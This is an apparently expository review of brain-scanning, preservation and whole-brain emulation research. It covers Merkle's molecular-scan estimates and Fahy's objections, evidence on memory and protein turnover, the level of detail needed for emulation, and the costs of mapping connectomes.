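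A water molecule has three atoms, so describing it atom by atom would take 300 bits. But water molecules all have the same shape, so Merkle's 1989 article records the position of the oxygen atom (99 bits), the type of molecule (20 bits, enough for a million types) and the molecule's orientation (30 bits, 10 for each axis of rotation). That makes 149 bits, which Merkle rounds to 150. A protein with thousands of atoms also takes 150 bits, as long as it has folded into its usual shape.

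Recording each molecule's position relative to its neighbour saves more bits, because molecules in the brain lie close together. If each molecule lies within 10 nanometres of the last, each coordinate needs only 10 bits instead of 33, since 10 nanometres contain 1,000 steps of 0.01 nanometres. Each molecule then takes 80 bits, with 30 for position, 20 for type and 30 for orientation. Merkle thought that further tricks could bring this down to 50 or fewer. All these figures are approximate. The 1994 revision cites an older calculation by Dancoff and Quastler that needed only 24.5 bits per atom, while in 2018 Merkle allowed 126 bits for an atom and 200 for a molecule.

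The total depends much more on how many things the scanner has to list. Merkle estimated that a brain contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ protein molecules, 2 × 10²³ lipid molecules (the fats that form cell membranes) and 4 × 10²⁵ water molecules. The water alone has over 10²⁶ atoms, so a list of every atom would take more than 10²⁸ bits. Nobody needs to know where each water molecule was, though, and listing only the other molecules, at 50 bits each, would take about 10²⁵ bits, the size Merkle gives for his database.

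Merkle assumed that a future memory device could store one bit in 10 atoms, so the atom-by-atom list would fit in a block of somewhat over a cubic metre. *On the mathematical architecture of a large fractal* suggests that a memory cell would need at least 100 atoms and probably about 1,000. At 1,000 atoms, the block would be a hundred times larger, about the volume of a small flat. The shorter list would still need only about a tenth of a cubic metre, so storage is not a serious objection to the plan.

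Merkle then considered leaving out details that living cells don't preserve. A haemoglobin molecule tumbles inside its red blood cell, and most membrane proteins drift within their membrane, so it is enough to record which cell or membrane each was in. One could record a mitochondrion, the structure that supplies a cell with energy, by its location and size, because all mitochondria do the same job. One could even describe a whole nerve cell by its shape and the type of synapse it makes with each neighbour, or a group of cells by the computation it performs.

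Each of these shortcuts replaces a measurement with an assumption about what matters. It is safe to assume that one water molecule is as good as another, and the assumption about mitochondria is plausible. The assumption that a neuron's shape and types of synapse are enough is roughly what Miller denied in his case against uploading, and an emulator would work from a description at that level anyway. In 1989 Merkle avoided the question by adopting "the narrowest possible philosophical stance", under which a successful repair returns the molecules to their original positions. The molecular scan is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance which shortcuts are safe.

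### How much of it a person remembers

In 1986 Thomas Landauer of Bell Labs estimated that people add one or two bits a second to their long-term memory as they read or look at pictures. Allowing for forgetting, he put the lifetime total at about 10⁹ bits, a little over 100 megabytes. Freitas uses 2 × 10⁹ bits to include skills such as playing the piano, and compares this to the text of 400 books.

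| What the record contains | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| Every atom in the brain | over 10²⁸ |
| Every protein and lipid molecule | 10²⁵ |
| One bit for each of 1,000 synapses on 10 billion cortical neurons | 10¹³ |
| What a person remembers, on Landauer's estimate | 10⁹ |

A molecular scan would therefore collect about ten million billion bits for every bit the person remembers. Freitas takes this gap as evidence that memories are robust. He divides the brain's parts by Landauer's total and gets up to 43 neurons, 100,000 synapses and 10¹¹ protein molecules for each remembered bit, so losing one neuron or a few thousand synapses should not erase anything. He adds that synapses replace half of their proteins every two to five days, while memories last for decades.

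Perry makes the same point with volumes in *Revival of Cryonics Patients*. If the brain spread its memories evenly, each bit would have a cube of tissue 87 micrometres wide, almost large enough to see with the naked eye. If memory used only a thousandth of that volume, each cube would still be over 8 micrometres wide, far larger than a synapse.

These are averages, and Landauer estimated only how much people can remember, not how the brain stores it. A memory may be a pattern across many neurons that other memories also use, in which case no particular cube of tissue holds any particular bit. Redundancy protects against random losses but not against a scan that can't detect the relevant kind of mark. If all 100,000 synapses stored their share of a bit in the position of a receptor, as may happen in the worms Hendricks described, a microscope that doesn't show receptors would miss the whole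 bit.

The robustness argument also weakens the case for recording every molecule, because a coarser scan might do just as well. Freitas accepts this, and his preferred "Plan A" scans the body at a resolution of about 100 nanometres and repairs the original cells. He reserves "Plan B", a scan of every atom followed by reconstruction, for patients with severe damage, or in case research shows that personal identity depends on finer structures. He estimates that either plan would cost around $2 million per person, but the figure for Plan B assumes that energy will be 100 times cheaper by the time somebody attempts it.

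### Three routes to revival

In one of the three routes in Merkle's own scheme, which he calls in situ repair, robots about two micrometres wide would tunnel through the frozen blood vessels to get within about 20 micrometres of every point in the brain. The robots would keep any tissue that still worked. Well-preserved regions could be warmed and repaired in a liquid state, and only badly damaged regions would need a local molecular scan and rebuilding.

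Molecular scan-and-restore treats the whole brain as a badly damaged region. Machines scan the brain, usually destroying it, and software corrects the damage in the resulting file. A "3D printer for atoms" then builds the corrected brain at low temperature, and the new brain is warmed very quickly. The remaining route, scan-to-emulation, starts with the same scan but uses it to build a program instead of a physical brain.

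Merkle proposes scanning the brain with scanning probe microscopes, which sense a surface with a tip about as wide as a molecule. Tips spaced 100 nanometres apart would cover the exposed face of the brain, so each would scan a square 100 nanometres on a side. At a resolution of 0.1 nanometres, that square contains a million pixels, which a tip reading 10 million pixels a second would cover in a tenth of a second. The machine would save several copies of the data, strip away the layer it had read and start on the next. Removing one nanometre per pass, it would advance 10 nanometres a second, or 864,000 nanometres a day. Merkle rounds this to a millimetre, which gives about 100 days for a brain 100 millimetres thick.

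A square face 100 millimetres wide is 10⁸ nanometres across. With tips spaced 100 nanometres apart, each row needs 10⁶ tips, and the whole face needs 10⁶ × 10⁶, or a trillion. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone could build such an array.

Merkle's arithmetic is too optimistic, even on his own figures. Atoms lie a few tenths of a nanometre apart, so a machine that took one reading per nanometre of depth would miss many of them. Elsewhere in the same article, he divides the brain into 10²⁷ cubes, each 0.1 nanometres on a side. A trillion tips, each reading 10 million cubes a second, would read 10¹⁹ cubes a second and take 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, to finish, not counting the time needed to strip the layers. The longer scan does little harm to the proposal because the patient is frozen. Freitas allows 39 months to scan a whole body atom by atom, at one slice 200 nanometres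 thick every 10 seconds.

### Letting physics do the simulating

The best argument for rebuilding a brain from a scan is that the builder doesn't need to know the rules that neurons and synapses follow, as someone writing an emulation does. An ion channel put back in the right stretch of membrane will open and close as ion channels do, whether or not anyone understands what it contributes to thought. The same goes for neuromodulators, glia and any mechanism that neuroscientists haven't discovered yet, so long as it consists of molecules in particular places. A rebuilt brain also doesn't need a computer to run on, whereas a program that tracked individual molecules would need vastly more computing power than a coarser emulation.

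A molecular copy therefore doesn't depend on several of the roadmap's assumptions. It includes every scale down to the molecule, so it doesn't matter whether the brain has scale separation or whether a program could reproduce brain activity. Merkle made a similar point in 1991, writing that people can be highly confident that a human brain supports consciousness and thought. Nobody can be as confident that an artificial one does.

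The builder wouldn't have to be perfect either. Even in a healthy cell, ribosomes, which build proteins, insert the wrong amino acid about once in every 10,000. Merkle argued that rebuilding errors at about that rate would make no difference.

The argument works best for a brain in good condition. An exact copy of a damaged brain would have the same damage, so someone rebuilding a cryonics patient would first have to work out from the scan what the healthy tissue had looked like. That would take a great deal of knowledge about healthy cells, but still no theory of how they produce thoughts. The builder would also have to bring the motionless copy to life by warming it, removing any supports and starting its metabolism, without destroying the structure reproduced from the scan.

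In 1989 Merkle called molecular repair technically more difficult than constructing an artificial brain, but preferred it because more people would accept the result. He told Fahy in 1991 that an artificial brain was technically the simplest approach, and wrote in 2018 that scan-to-emulation "might be simpler" than scan-and-restore because nobody would have to rebuild a body.

That comparison accounts for the fact that an emulator doesn't have to build a body, but it omits the work of finding the rules the emulation needs. Merkle proposes finding them by placing tiny devices beside the neurons of a living brain to log every nerve impulse. Software would then infer from the log how the cells connect and respond. He concedes that recording alone might not be enough. Suppose a circuit with three inputs fires whenever any two of them are on. If the third input never happens to be on together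 with either of the others, an observer will conclude that the circuit has only two inputs. The devices might therefore have to inject signals as well.

He would also use emulations to test rebuilding. In his view, reviving a human volunteer by an untried method would be unethical because it might create a new person who had never consented. He would instead make one emulation from impulses logged during the volunteer's life and another from a scan of the preserved brain, then compare the two without running either. Under this protocol, nobody would rebuild a human being until researchers had solved most of the problem of emulation, so in practice rebuilding would lose much of its advantage over emulation.

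### Fahy's objections

Fahy (1991), in *Molecular Repair of the Brain*, reviewed the 1989 article as a cryobiologist and concentrated on the building step. Merkle had suggested working near the temperature of liquid nitrogen, where nothing decays. Fahy replied that assemblers would have to do chemistry there, and that ordinary chemistry needs heat. Enzymes use the thermal energy of surrounding molecules to make and break bonds. That energy is missing below the glass transition, the temperature at which a liquid becomes too stiff for its molecules to move around. An assembler would have to tear molecules apart or slam them together, and Fahy doubted that it could hold them firmly enough to do so.

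Merkle answered that some molecules need almost no heat to react. A radical, which has an unpaired electron, will bond with nearly anything it touches. This makes radicals hard to use in a flask but useful to a machine that controls what they touch. An assembler could pull a hydrogen atom off each of two molecules and bring the exposed bonds together. It could also use pressure. Fahy had given 15,000 atmospheres as an example of the enormous pressures required, and Merkle pointed out that experimenters had already reached 1.7 million.

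Freitas reports that experimenters first made and broke chosen bonds by mechanical force alone in 2003, which supports Merkle on single bonds. Fahy more broadly doubted whether such reactions could replace most of ordinary chemistry. Rebuilding a brain would take more than putting molecules in place, because chemical bonds tie many of its proteins to the cell's internal skeleton, and a builder would have to remake those bonds in the cold.

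Fahy also thought it made no sense to build healthy tissue at −196 °C. A working mitochondrion contains liquid water, which would turn to ice within microseconds of warming. Merkle had proposed warming the brain too fast for ice to form, and Fahy calculated that the tissue might then expand at 18,000 kilometres an hour. Merkle answered that the builder could instead add antifreeze chemicals to the tissue, as Fahy had proposed, then warm it slowly, and could leave tiny gaps to absorb the expansion. Many of Fahy's other examples, such as lipids that won't fit back into a shrunken membrane, concerned repairs to physical tissue. Merkle replied that his software would make those repairs in the database, before anybody built anything.

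Merkle did better on most points, but Fahy was right about the main weakness of the 1989 article, which explained at length how to store and process the information but hardly touched on how to assemble a brain. Merkle more or less agreed, writing that the unconvincing part was "the part not written". In his reply he listed five ways to build a real brain, including assembly in a dried state and the guided growth of new cells under the control of tiny computers, but he did not work any of them out in detail.

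Alcor's *"Realistic" Scenario for Nanotechnological Repair of the Frozen Human Brain* (1991) took the opposite approach to Merkle's, proposing as little intervention as possible. Machines would fix the gross damage at between −100 and −30 °C, then warm the tissue further and leave much of the remaining repair to the cells themselves. The paper gave tracking individual sodium atoms as an example of an unnecessary task.

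By 2022 Fahy had become much more favorable to the enterprise. He wrote that Freitas had described "technically defensible" technologies that might repair virtually any injury cryonics causes, though he added that no such proposal could prove cryonics would work. He endorsed the sequence of steps for repairing the original tissue in place, which does not require taking the brain apart and rebuilding it.

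## How much biological detail a faithful copy needs

Anyone who scans a brain in less than full molecular detail has to decide which details matter. If connections and synaptic strengths are enough, electron microscopes may capture most of what a copy needs. If the receptors at each synapse also matter, the scan has to label proteins, the model has to include the receptors, and anyone trying to edit one memory has to search among them. The answer also matters for rebuilding a brain from a full molecular scan, because it determines which assembly errors are harmless.

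### Where fine detail might drop out

The emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom propose is feasible only if the brain has scale separation, meaning a wide gap in size, energy or speed between the processes being simulated and the finer ones left out. Lasers and logic circuits have such a gap. In a logic circuit, any voltage within a certain range counts as a 1, so small errors disappear at every step instead of accumulating. Turbulent fluids have no such gap, because large swirls break up into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones still.

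The brain resembles both kinds of system. The all-or-nothing spike discards small differences in voltage, much as a logic circuit does. But a tiny difference can also determine whether a neuron near its threshold fires, and the network may then amplify the effect.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several levels at which modellers might be able to leave out finer detail. They might replace the chemistry inside a synapse with a simple rule for its effect on signals. They might track the concentration of each chemical instead of individual molecules, as chemists do when they calculate the speed of a reaction. Less probably, they might treat a minicolumn, a vertical group of roughly a hundred neurons in the cortex, as a single unit.

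Some reactions in a synaptic spine, the tiny bump on a dendrite that receives a signal, involve so few molecules that chance decides the outcome, and concentrations describe them poorly. Sandberg and Bostrom propose adding random noise of the right size to the model. This would reproduce the brain's variability without tracking individual molecules, unless the apparent noise carries information, and they knew of no evidence that it does.

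### Memories that outlast their molecules

The brain constantly replaces its proteins. In *Precisely measured protein lifetimes in the mouse brain reveal differences across tissues*, Fornasiero, Mandad and colleagues (2018) fed mice a heavy form of the amino acid lysine for up to 21 days. New proteins incorporated the heavy lysine, so the team could tell them from old ones and work out how quickly the mice replaced about 3,500 brain proteins. For most proteins in the cortex, half the copies disappeared within 3 to 13 days. For the fast-acting receptors that respond to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter, this took 9 to 10 days. At that rate, only about one in a hundred billion of a mouse's current receptor molecules would remain after a year. *Metabolic Turnover of Synaptic Proteins* reports faster replacement in the neurons it covers, at about 0.7% of their synaptic protein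 every hour.

In the 1980s Francis Crick and John Lisman separately suggested how a memory could outlast the proteins that store it. If proteins at a synapse work as a group, the group can replace each protein that breaks down and keep the same arrangement.

Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*. PKMζ is an enzyme that strengthens synapses, and KIBRA is a protein that holds it in place. Each copy of either protein lasts only a few days. Mice learned to avoid a zone of a rotating arena where they received shocks. Four weeks later, the researchers injected the hippocampus with a drug that interferes with the binding of the two proteins. Two days after the injection, the memory was gone, although untreated mice still had it. The drug had left the brain by then, so it had not just blocked recall temporarily.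 Structure-prediction software suggested that the drug stops pairs of the proteins from joining into groups of six or more. These larger groups are only predicted, and the experiment used only five mice in each condition. *Sequential replacement of PSD95 subunits in postsynaptic supercomplexes* describes a similar process in PSD95, another synaptic protein. Copies in each PSD95 pair are replaced one at a time, most slowly in the cortex.

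A memory can't depend on particular molecules that have since disappeared. This counts strongly against needing level 10 of the roadmap's scale, at which a model tracks the position of every molecule. But breaking up a molecular complex with a drug erased the mice's memory, so the right kinds of molecules have to be at the right synapses. A modeller might summarise the complex as a single number, the strength of the synapse, plus a rule that keeps the number stable. The drug experiment doesn't show whether that summary would lose anything.

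Fornasiero and colleagues found that proteins in myelin, which insulates axons, and in the material between cells outlive the average, and that a few brain proteins last several hundred days. *Do Perineuronal Nets Stabilize the Engram of a Synaptic Circuit?* proposes that lifelong memories depend on stable material such as perineuronal nets, which are meshes of protein and sugar around some neurons. Otherwise, each generation of proteins would have to pass information to the next very faithfully for decades. If the proposal is right, a scan would have to record the nets, which an ordinary wiring map leaves out.

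*The Synaptic Theory of Memory* points out that memories often survive the loss of synapses, and that some persist through an insect's metamorphosis or a mammal's hibernation. It explains this by proposing that each memory is stored across a network of many synapses, so losing a few rarely erases it. If so, a scan could also miss some synapses and still capture most memories. Most experiments support the idea that the brain stores memories mainly in synapses, but Abraham, Jones and Glanzman wrote in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019) that conclusive evidence was still missing.

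### Brains that stop and start again

In some operations on the heart and aorta, surgeons cool the patient and then stop the circulation. Many teams first wait until the EEG, a recording of voltages on the scalp, is almost flat, which usually means below 2 microvolts for two or three minutes. *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* (McDevitt, Gul and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 40 studies covering 3,287 patients. Depending on the study, 0 to 21% of patients had neurological problems afterwards, ranging from confusion to paralysis. Most patients therefore woke without an obvious deficit, although doctors typically examined them only before they left hospital.

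Accidental cooling can be more extreme. *Survival from cardiac arrest at a core temperature of 14.0 °C* (Kano, Nagama and colleagues, 2026) describes a 70-year-old woman who collapsed in a street in Sapporo when the air was at about −10 °C. Her heart had stopped by the time the ambulance crew reached her. Doctors warmed her blood outside her body and restarted her heart. She regained consciousness on the fourth day, went home on day 68 and returned to living independently. The report describes no test of her older memories.

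A flat EEG doesn't prove that every neuron is silent. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* covers 36 patients. Nine had usable EEG recordings, and three of those showed slow delta waves while their circulation was stopped. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention people who recover from comas, but that is weaker evidence because the brain usually remains active during a coma.

These cases make it unlikely that a copy has to reproduce the pattern of firing at the moment of the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that a copy without that pattern would lose whatever the brain held only as activity, such as a phone number someone was about to dial, and probably the memory of the last moments before the scan.

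The cases provide much less evidence about structure, because a cold brain keeps most of its molecules roughly where they were. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) mentions an exception, in which spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and grow back in the same places on rewarming. Something other than the spines must therefore mark those places, and a scan of a cold brain that recorded only spines might miss it.

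### Simpler models of neurons

Modellers can reproduce much of what a neuron does with very little biology. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, a common kind of point neuron, has one equation:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t)

Here *u* is the voltage across the membrane, *u_rest* its resting value, *I* the incoming current, *R* the membrane's resistance and *τ* the time the voltage takes to leak away. When *u* reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. This model can't produce bursts of spikes, but the Izhikevich model, which has a second variable and four adjustable numbers, can.

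The Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952, at level 5, is a good example of scale separation inside a neuron. An axon has many sodium and potassium channels, which open and close partly at random. The model leaves out the individual channels and describes how easily each type of ion crosses the membrane as the voltage changes. It reproduces the shape and threshold of a real spike, though Hodgkin and Huxley developed it decades before anybody knew what an ion channel looked like.

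A compartment model can divide one neuron into thousands of segments, but two to five are thought to be enough in many situations, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who cite a 2020 analysis by Joe Carlsmith. A model with fewer segments can lose some of what dendrites do, such as producing local spikes or responding only when two inputs arrive together.

Simulating a neuron atom by atom is out of reach because such simulations usually cover at most a few microseconds, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect atomic simulations to be useful mainly for estimating the parameters of simpler models. This approach assumes that the simpler models can work without the atomic detail.

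Success with single neurons is encouraging but limited evidence. A model fitted to one cell under steady conditions might fail when the chemistry around the cell changes, as it does whenever an animal becomes hungry, frightened or sleepy.

### What a spiking model leaves out

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom informally estimated how likely it was that an emulation would have to include various complicating features, and how hard each would be to implement.

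| Feature | What an emulation would have to add | Likelihood that it is necessary | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synapses | One to three more variables per synapse | Very likely | Minor |
| Undiscovered transmitters and neuromodulators | The same treatment as known ones | Very likely | Minor |
| Undiscovered ion channels | The same treatment as known ones | Very likely | Minor |
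| Chemicals that diffuse between cells | A diffusion model and the geometry of the gaps | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| The body's chemistry | Levels of hormones, nutrients and other compounds | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| New neurons and regrowing dendrites | A model of how cells grow and move | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glia | More compartments, updated more slowly | Possible | Minor |
| Electric fields between neighbouring neurons | A fine-grained model of the field | Possible | Medium |
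| Activity at the moment of scanning | A scan that captures a working brain | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Quantum computation | Quantum hardware and a new kind of scan | Very unlikely | Profound |

The last column mostly reflects how hard it would be to run the extra equations once somebody had them. Sandberg and Bostrom considered neuromodulators probably crucial and rated their difficulty as minor, but elsewhere called measuring and modelling the effects of neuromodulators "a sizeable challenge".

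Neuroscientists knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators in 2008. The list is probably finite. The human genome encodes about 800 receptors of the family that detects most neuromodulators, and roughly half of them serve the senses. In 2003, researchers did not know which molecules bind to 150 to 200 of the rest. They were matching seven or eight receptors a year to their molecules, which suggested that around 50 transmitters remained to be found. Some signals may not use these receptors. For instance, the worm *C. elegans* uses protons to time its defecation.

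Neuropeptides make the problem harder, because the brain has no specific mechanism for clearing them and their effects can last a long time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that worms lacking particular peptides show many behavioural defects, and that peptides regulate feeding, aggression and sleep in flies. But nobody knows how much neuropeptides contribute to the brain's information processing overall.

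An emulation would have to track the concentration of each chemical around every neuron, which cells have receptors for it, and what those receptors do. Tracking the concentrations is manageable. Simulations suggest that neurons can detect dopamine released at a synapse up to 20 micrometres away, and nitric oxide can spread 100 to 200 micrometres. Dividing a human brain into cubes 10 micrometres wide and tracking 200 chemicals in each would take about 280 trillion numbers, roughly as many as the brain has synapses. The receptors and their effects are harder, because researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of these chemicals in living brains.

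Ion channels and receptors present a similar problem. The voltage-gated channel family has at least 143 genes, and neurons combine and modify the resulting proteins to make at least ten times as many variants. Adding channels moves a model from level 4 to level 5 and requires perhaps ten to a hundred times as much computation per neuron. The scan would also have to label the channels, unless experiments showed that a neuron's type reliably predicts which channels it has.

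Changes in synapses are easier to describe. In the Tsodyks–Markram model, each synapse has a pool of resources that shrinks whenever it transmits and then recovers, so a rapid series of spikes has less and less effect. Longer-lasting learning needs another rule, such as strengthening a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. Dendrites also grow and retract over months. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation could probably leave out new neurons if it only had to run for a few days, but leaving them out would be riskier in an upload meant to run for years.

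Gap junctions need only one extra number per connected pair of cells, for how easily current passes between them, but the scan has to find the junctions. Models that leave them out can still reproduce some behaviour, so their importance is hard to judge.

Glia release neurotransmitters that can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, and waves of calcium spread through networks of glia. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that including glia in as much detail as neurons would increase storage at least tenfold. That estimate now looks too high, since the human brain has only about as many glia as neurons. Glial calcium signals take seconds or longer, so computation would increase less than storage. Storing the electric fields between neurons would take about 10 more terabytes, and these fields seem to matter only in a few places, such as parts of the olfactory system.

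A model built of minicolumns instead of individual spiking neurons would need only about a hundredth as many units. But a faithful copy would probably have to model individual neurons, because stimulating a single neuron swayed an animal's decision in one experiment.

### Quantum proposals

A few writers, notably the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, have proposed that quantum effects are essential to the mind. Hameroff locates these effects in microtubules, protein tubes inside cells. If each of the brain's microtubules stored one quantum bit, no ordinary computer could run an emulation, which would need a quantum computer with about 10¹⁶ quantum bits.

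Max Tegmark, also a physicist, replied in 2000 by calculating how quickly decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings destroys a quantum state, would occur in neurons. He found that it would take between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten orders of magnitude faster than ordinary neural activity, so a quantum state would vanish long before a neuron could use it. Supporters answered that some mechanism might protect the states for longer. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence that the brain needs anything beyond ordinary quantum chemistry, which an emulator can treat as part of the behaviour of molecules.

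### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists about the physical basis of long-term memory between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on engrams or related topics, and 279 had presented work at COSYNE, a computational and systems neuroscience conference. The response rates were only 12.1% and 7.3%, respectively. The invitations mentioned memory but not emulation, which should have reduced bias towards people already interested in uploading. One of the authors works for a foundation concerned with biostasis, the preservation of people for possible later revival.

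Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Only 45.6% agreed that sufficiently advanced science could in theory read even one specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of an animal's entire brain, including its biomolecules. Another 32.1% disagreed.

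When asked what else someone might need to decode a memory, 46.5% of respondents chose recordings of brain activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. The second requirement applies to decoding a memory, not to copying it.

Most respondents thought a snapshot could ignore atomic features, but most also thought it would have to record the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. This is compatible with the 70.5% who favoured connections and strengths if a synapse's strength depends on its receptors, because measuring the strength might then require finding those molecules.

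The researchers also asked about a brain preserved under ideal conditions with aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes tissue chemically before cooling it. The median estimate of the chance that it would retain enough information to decode some memories was 41%. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few were close to the median. The median was 30% among the engram researchers and 50% in the COSYNE group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

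For a full emulation that reproduced the animal's memories, the median estimate was 40% if researchers had recorded activity only in other members of the species. It rose to 62% if they had also recorded from that animal's own cells before preserving it. The increase suggests that many respondents doubt that general rules plus one brain's structure would be enough, though people emulating human brains will probably have to rely on that method. The median respondent gave even odds of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. The human date is about 75 years later than Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation.

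People who preserve brains have to choose what to keep before anyone knows how much detail a faithful copy needs. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports that most of them favour keeping as much molecular structure as possible. This is sensible because a future scan can leave out unneeded detail but can't recover detail that preservation destroyed.

### Finding the level by experiment

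Researchers could find out how much detail matters by modelling one small animal at several levels of detail and seeing where adding more stops improving the predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a similar "detail-first" strategy, in which researchers would collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, then use the data to work out which biological features a faithful emulation needs.

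The team would start with a spiking model of one animal, then build others that added ion channels, gap junctions, neuromodulators and glia in turn. It would fit each model to part of the data and test it on the rest, including the animal's responses when an experimenter stimulated or silenced particular neurons. The right level of detail is that of the least detailed model whose prediction error is about as small as the variation in the animal's own responses when the experimenter repeats the same trial. If the error stopped falling while still well above that variation, either every model lacked something important or the team had fitted them badly.

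It would be difficult to tell those two explanations apart. A more detailed model has more adjustable parameters, so with too little data it may predict worse than a simpler one even if the added biology matters. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first emulations to be more detailed than later ones because nobody would yet know what was safe to remove. One way around the problem is to get a detailed model working first, then remove one feature at a time.

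Current recordings are also too limited. Researchers have recorded about half of the worm's neurons at once, and about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes. ZAPBench measures how well models of the zebrafish predict 30 seconds of activity in over 70,000 neurons from the previous 10 seconds. Its data have one reading per second, so many spikes can occur between readings. Such a test could not reliably show whether a spiking model was better than one that tracked only average activity.

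The comparison would have to run long enough to include learning. A model that leaves out synapse growth might match a fish perfectly for an hour but fail to retain learning for a week. The right level of detail for a worm might also be wrong for a mammal, because most of the worm's neurons signal with graded changes in voltage instead of full spikes. The zebrafish, as a vertebrate, would be a better guide, but researchers would still have to repeat the test on mouse cortex before relying on the answer for a human brain.

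## Mapping the wiring of a whole brain

To find out which details matter, researchers would need the connectome of an animal whose activity they had also recorded, and to copy a person they would need that person's connectome. Making a connectome takes seven steps: preserving the tissue, slicing it, imaging the slices, aligning the images, tracing neurons through them, proofreading the tracing and finding the synapses. Researchers have taken a fly's whole nervous system through all seven steps, but never a mammal's. A mouse brain is thousands of times larger than a fly's, and some steps get harder much faster than others as brain size increases.

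### Preserving the tissue

To preserve a mouse brain, technicians pump a fixative such as formaldehyde through the animal's blood vessels. The fixative links proteins into a mesh that holds everything in place at room temperature. That is enough for a brain that will go under the microscope soon, but a person's brain might have to wait decades for a scanner. Song and Dever explain in *Brain Freeze* that fixed tissue eventually breaks down even in a refrigerator, and that ordinary freezing damages it.

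Aurelia Song developed aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation to preserve brains while at the cryobiology company 21st Century Medicine, and published the method with Fahy in 2015. Technicians first perfuse the brain with fixative. They then slowly add antifreeze chemicals until water can't form crystals at any temperature, and cool the brain until it sets as a glass. Song and Dever use the rule of thumb that chemical reactions slow by half for every 10 °C of cooling. By that rule, cooling with liquid nitrogen halves their speed about 22 times, so decay that would otherwise take one second takes 48 days.

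Microscope images suggest that the method works well. Hayworth examined samples from preserved rabbit and pig brains at 10-nanometre resolution and found that the synapses were crisp and he could trace the neurons' fibres. The method later won the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes for both small and large mammals. Cryonics companies had failed to meet the prize requirements in five years of trying, even when a third party tested their methods under ideal laboratory conditions. Their antifreeze, used without fixative, draws water out of the brain and shrinks it.

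Nobody knows how to reverse fixation, so a fixed brain will not work again and is useful only as a record to scan. Unfixed tissue can recover some function after storage. Researchers have vitrified half-millimetre slices of rat and rabbit hippocampus without fixative, stored them for months at −130 °C and rewarmed them, and the slices could still strengthen their synapses in response to stimulation.

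The laboratory results also depend on starting quickly. In the 1980s, Mike Darwin and Jerry Leaf of Alcor varied the delay between a cat's last heartbeat and the start of perfusion. After 30 minutes, the tissue often looked healthy under a light microscope, but an electron microscope showed extensive damage to the synapses. Blood also tends not to flow back properly once circulation has stopped, which would presumably keep fixative out of some regions too. People often die at night, alone or after days in a coma, so a good human preservation would probably have to begin at or before the moment of death. Hayworth wants the law to let terminally ill patients choose the procedure before their hearts stop.

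Song believes the technique can reliably preserve the information that makes up a person, if current neuroscience is right about where the brain stores it. Song is not a neutral judge, and neuroscientists were less confident in a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues. Nobody has yet tested the claim by reading a memory out of a preserved brain.

### Slicing and imaging

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Researchers therefore want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. At 20 nanometres, a human brain contains about 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels, roughly one for every square millimetre of dry land on Earth.

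Before imaging, technicians soak the tissue in osmium or another heavy metal to make the cell membranes stand out. The metal spreads slowly, so laboratories usually work with pieces about a millimetre thick. Larger brains are harder to cut smoothly into such slabs, and any tissue lost at a cut breaks every fibre that ran through it. Shawn Mikula has stained an intact mouse brain well enough for electron microscopy, but nobody has done this with a human brain.

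Microscopists can cut the slabs into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick with a diamond knife, or use an ion beam to shave 5 to 20 nanometres off the surface between photographs. The ion beam gives equally sharp detail in all three directions, which makes tracing easier, but it is slow. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025, the preprint of the male fly map) reports that seven ion-beam microscopes took 13 months to collect 160 trillion voxels from 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue. At that pace, the same seven microscopes would need about 6,600 years to image a mouse brain, which has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres.

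Multi-beam microscopes are much faster because they scan many small patches at once, currently with up to 91 beams. They can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the average at 100 to 200 million after allowing for downtime and sample changes. At 200 million voxels a second, twenty machines could image a mouse brain at 10 nanometres in four years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger and would take about 190,000 years of machine time, or 19,000 microscopes running for a decade. These advanced microscopes cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, so buying them alone could cost up to $190 billion.

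### Aligning, tracing and proofreading

Software has to align each image with the next before it can trace anything through them, and misalignment is a leading cause of tracing errors. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 sections if each is 20 nanometres thick. The best alignment software leaves as few as 0.06% of pairs of neighbouring images misaligned, but at that rate the axon would still cross about 30 misalignments.

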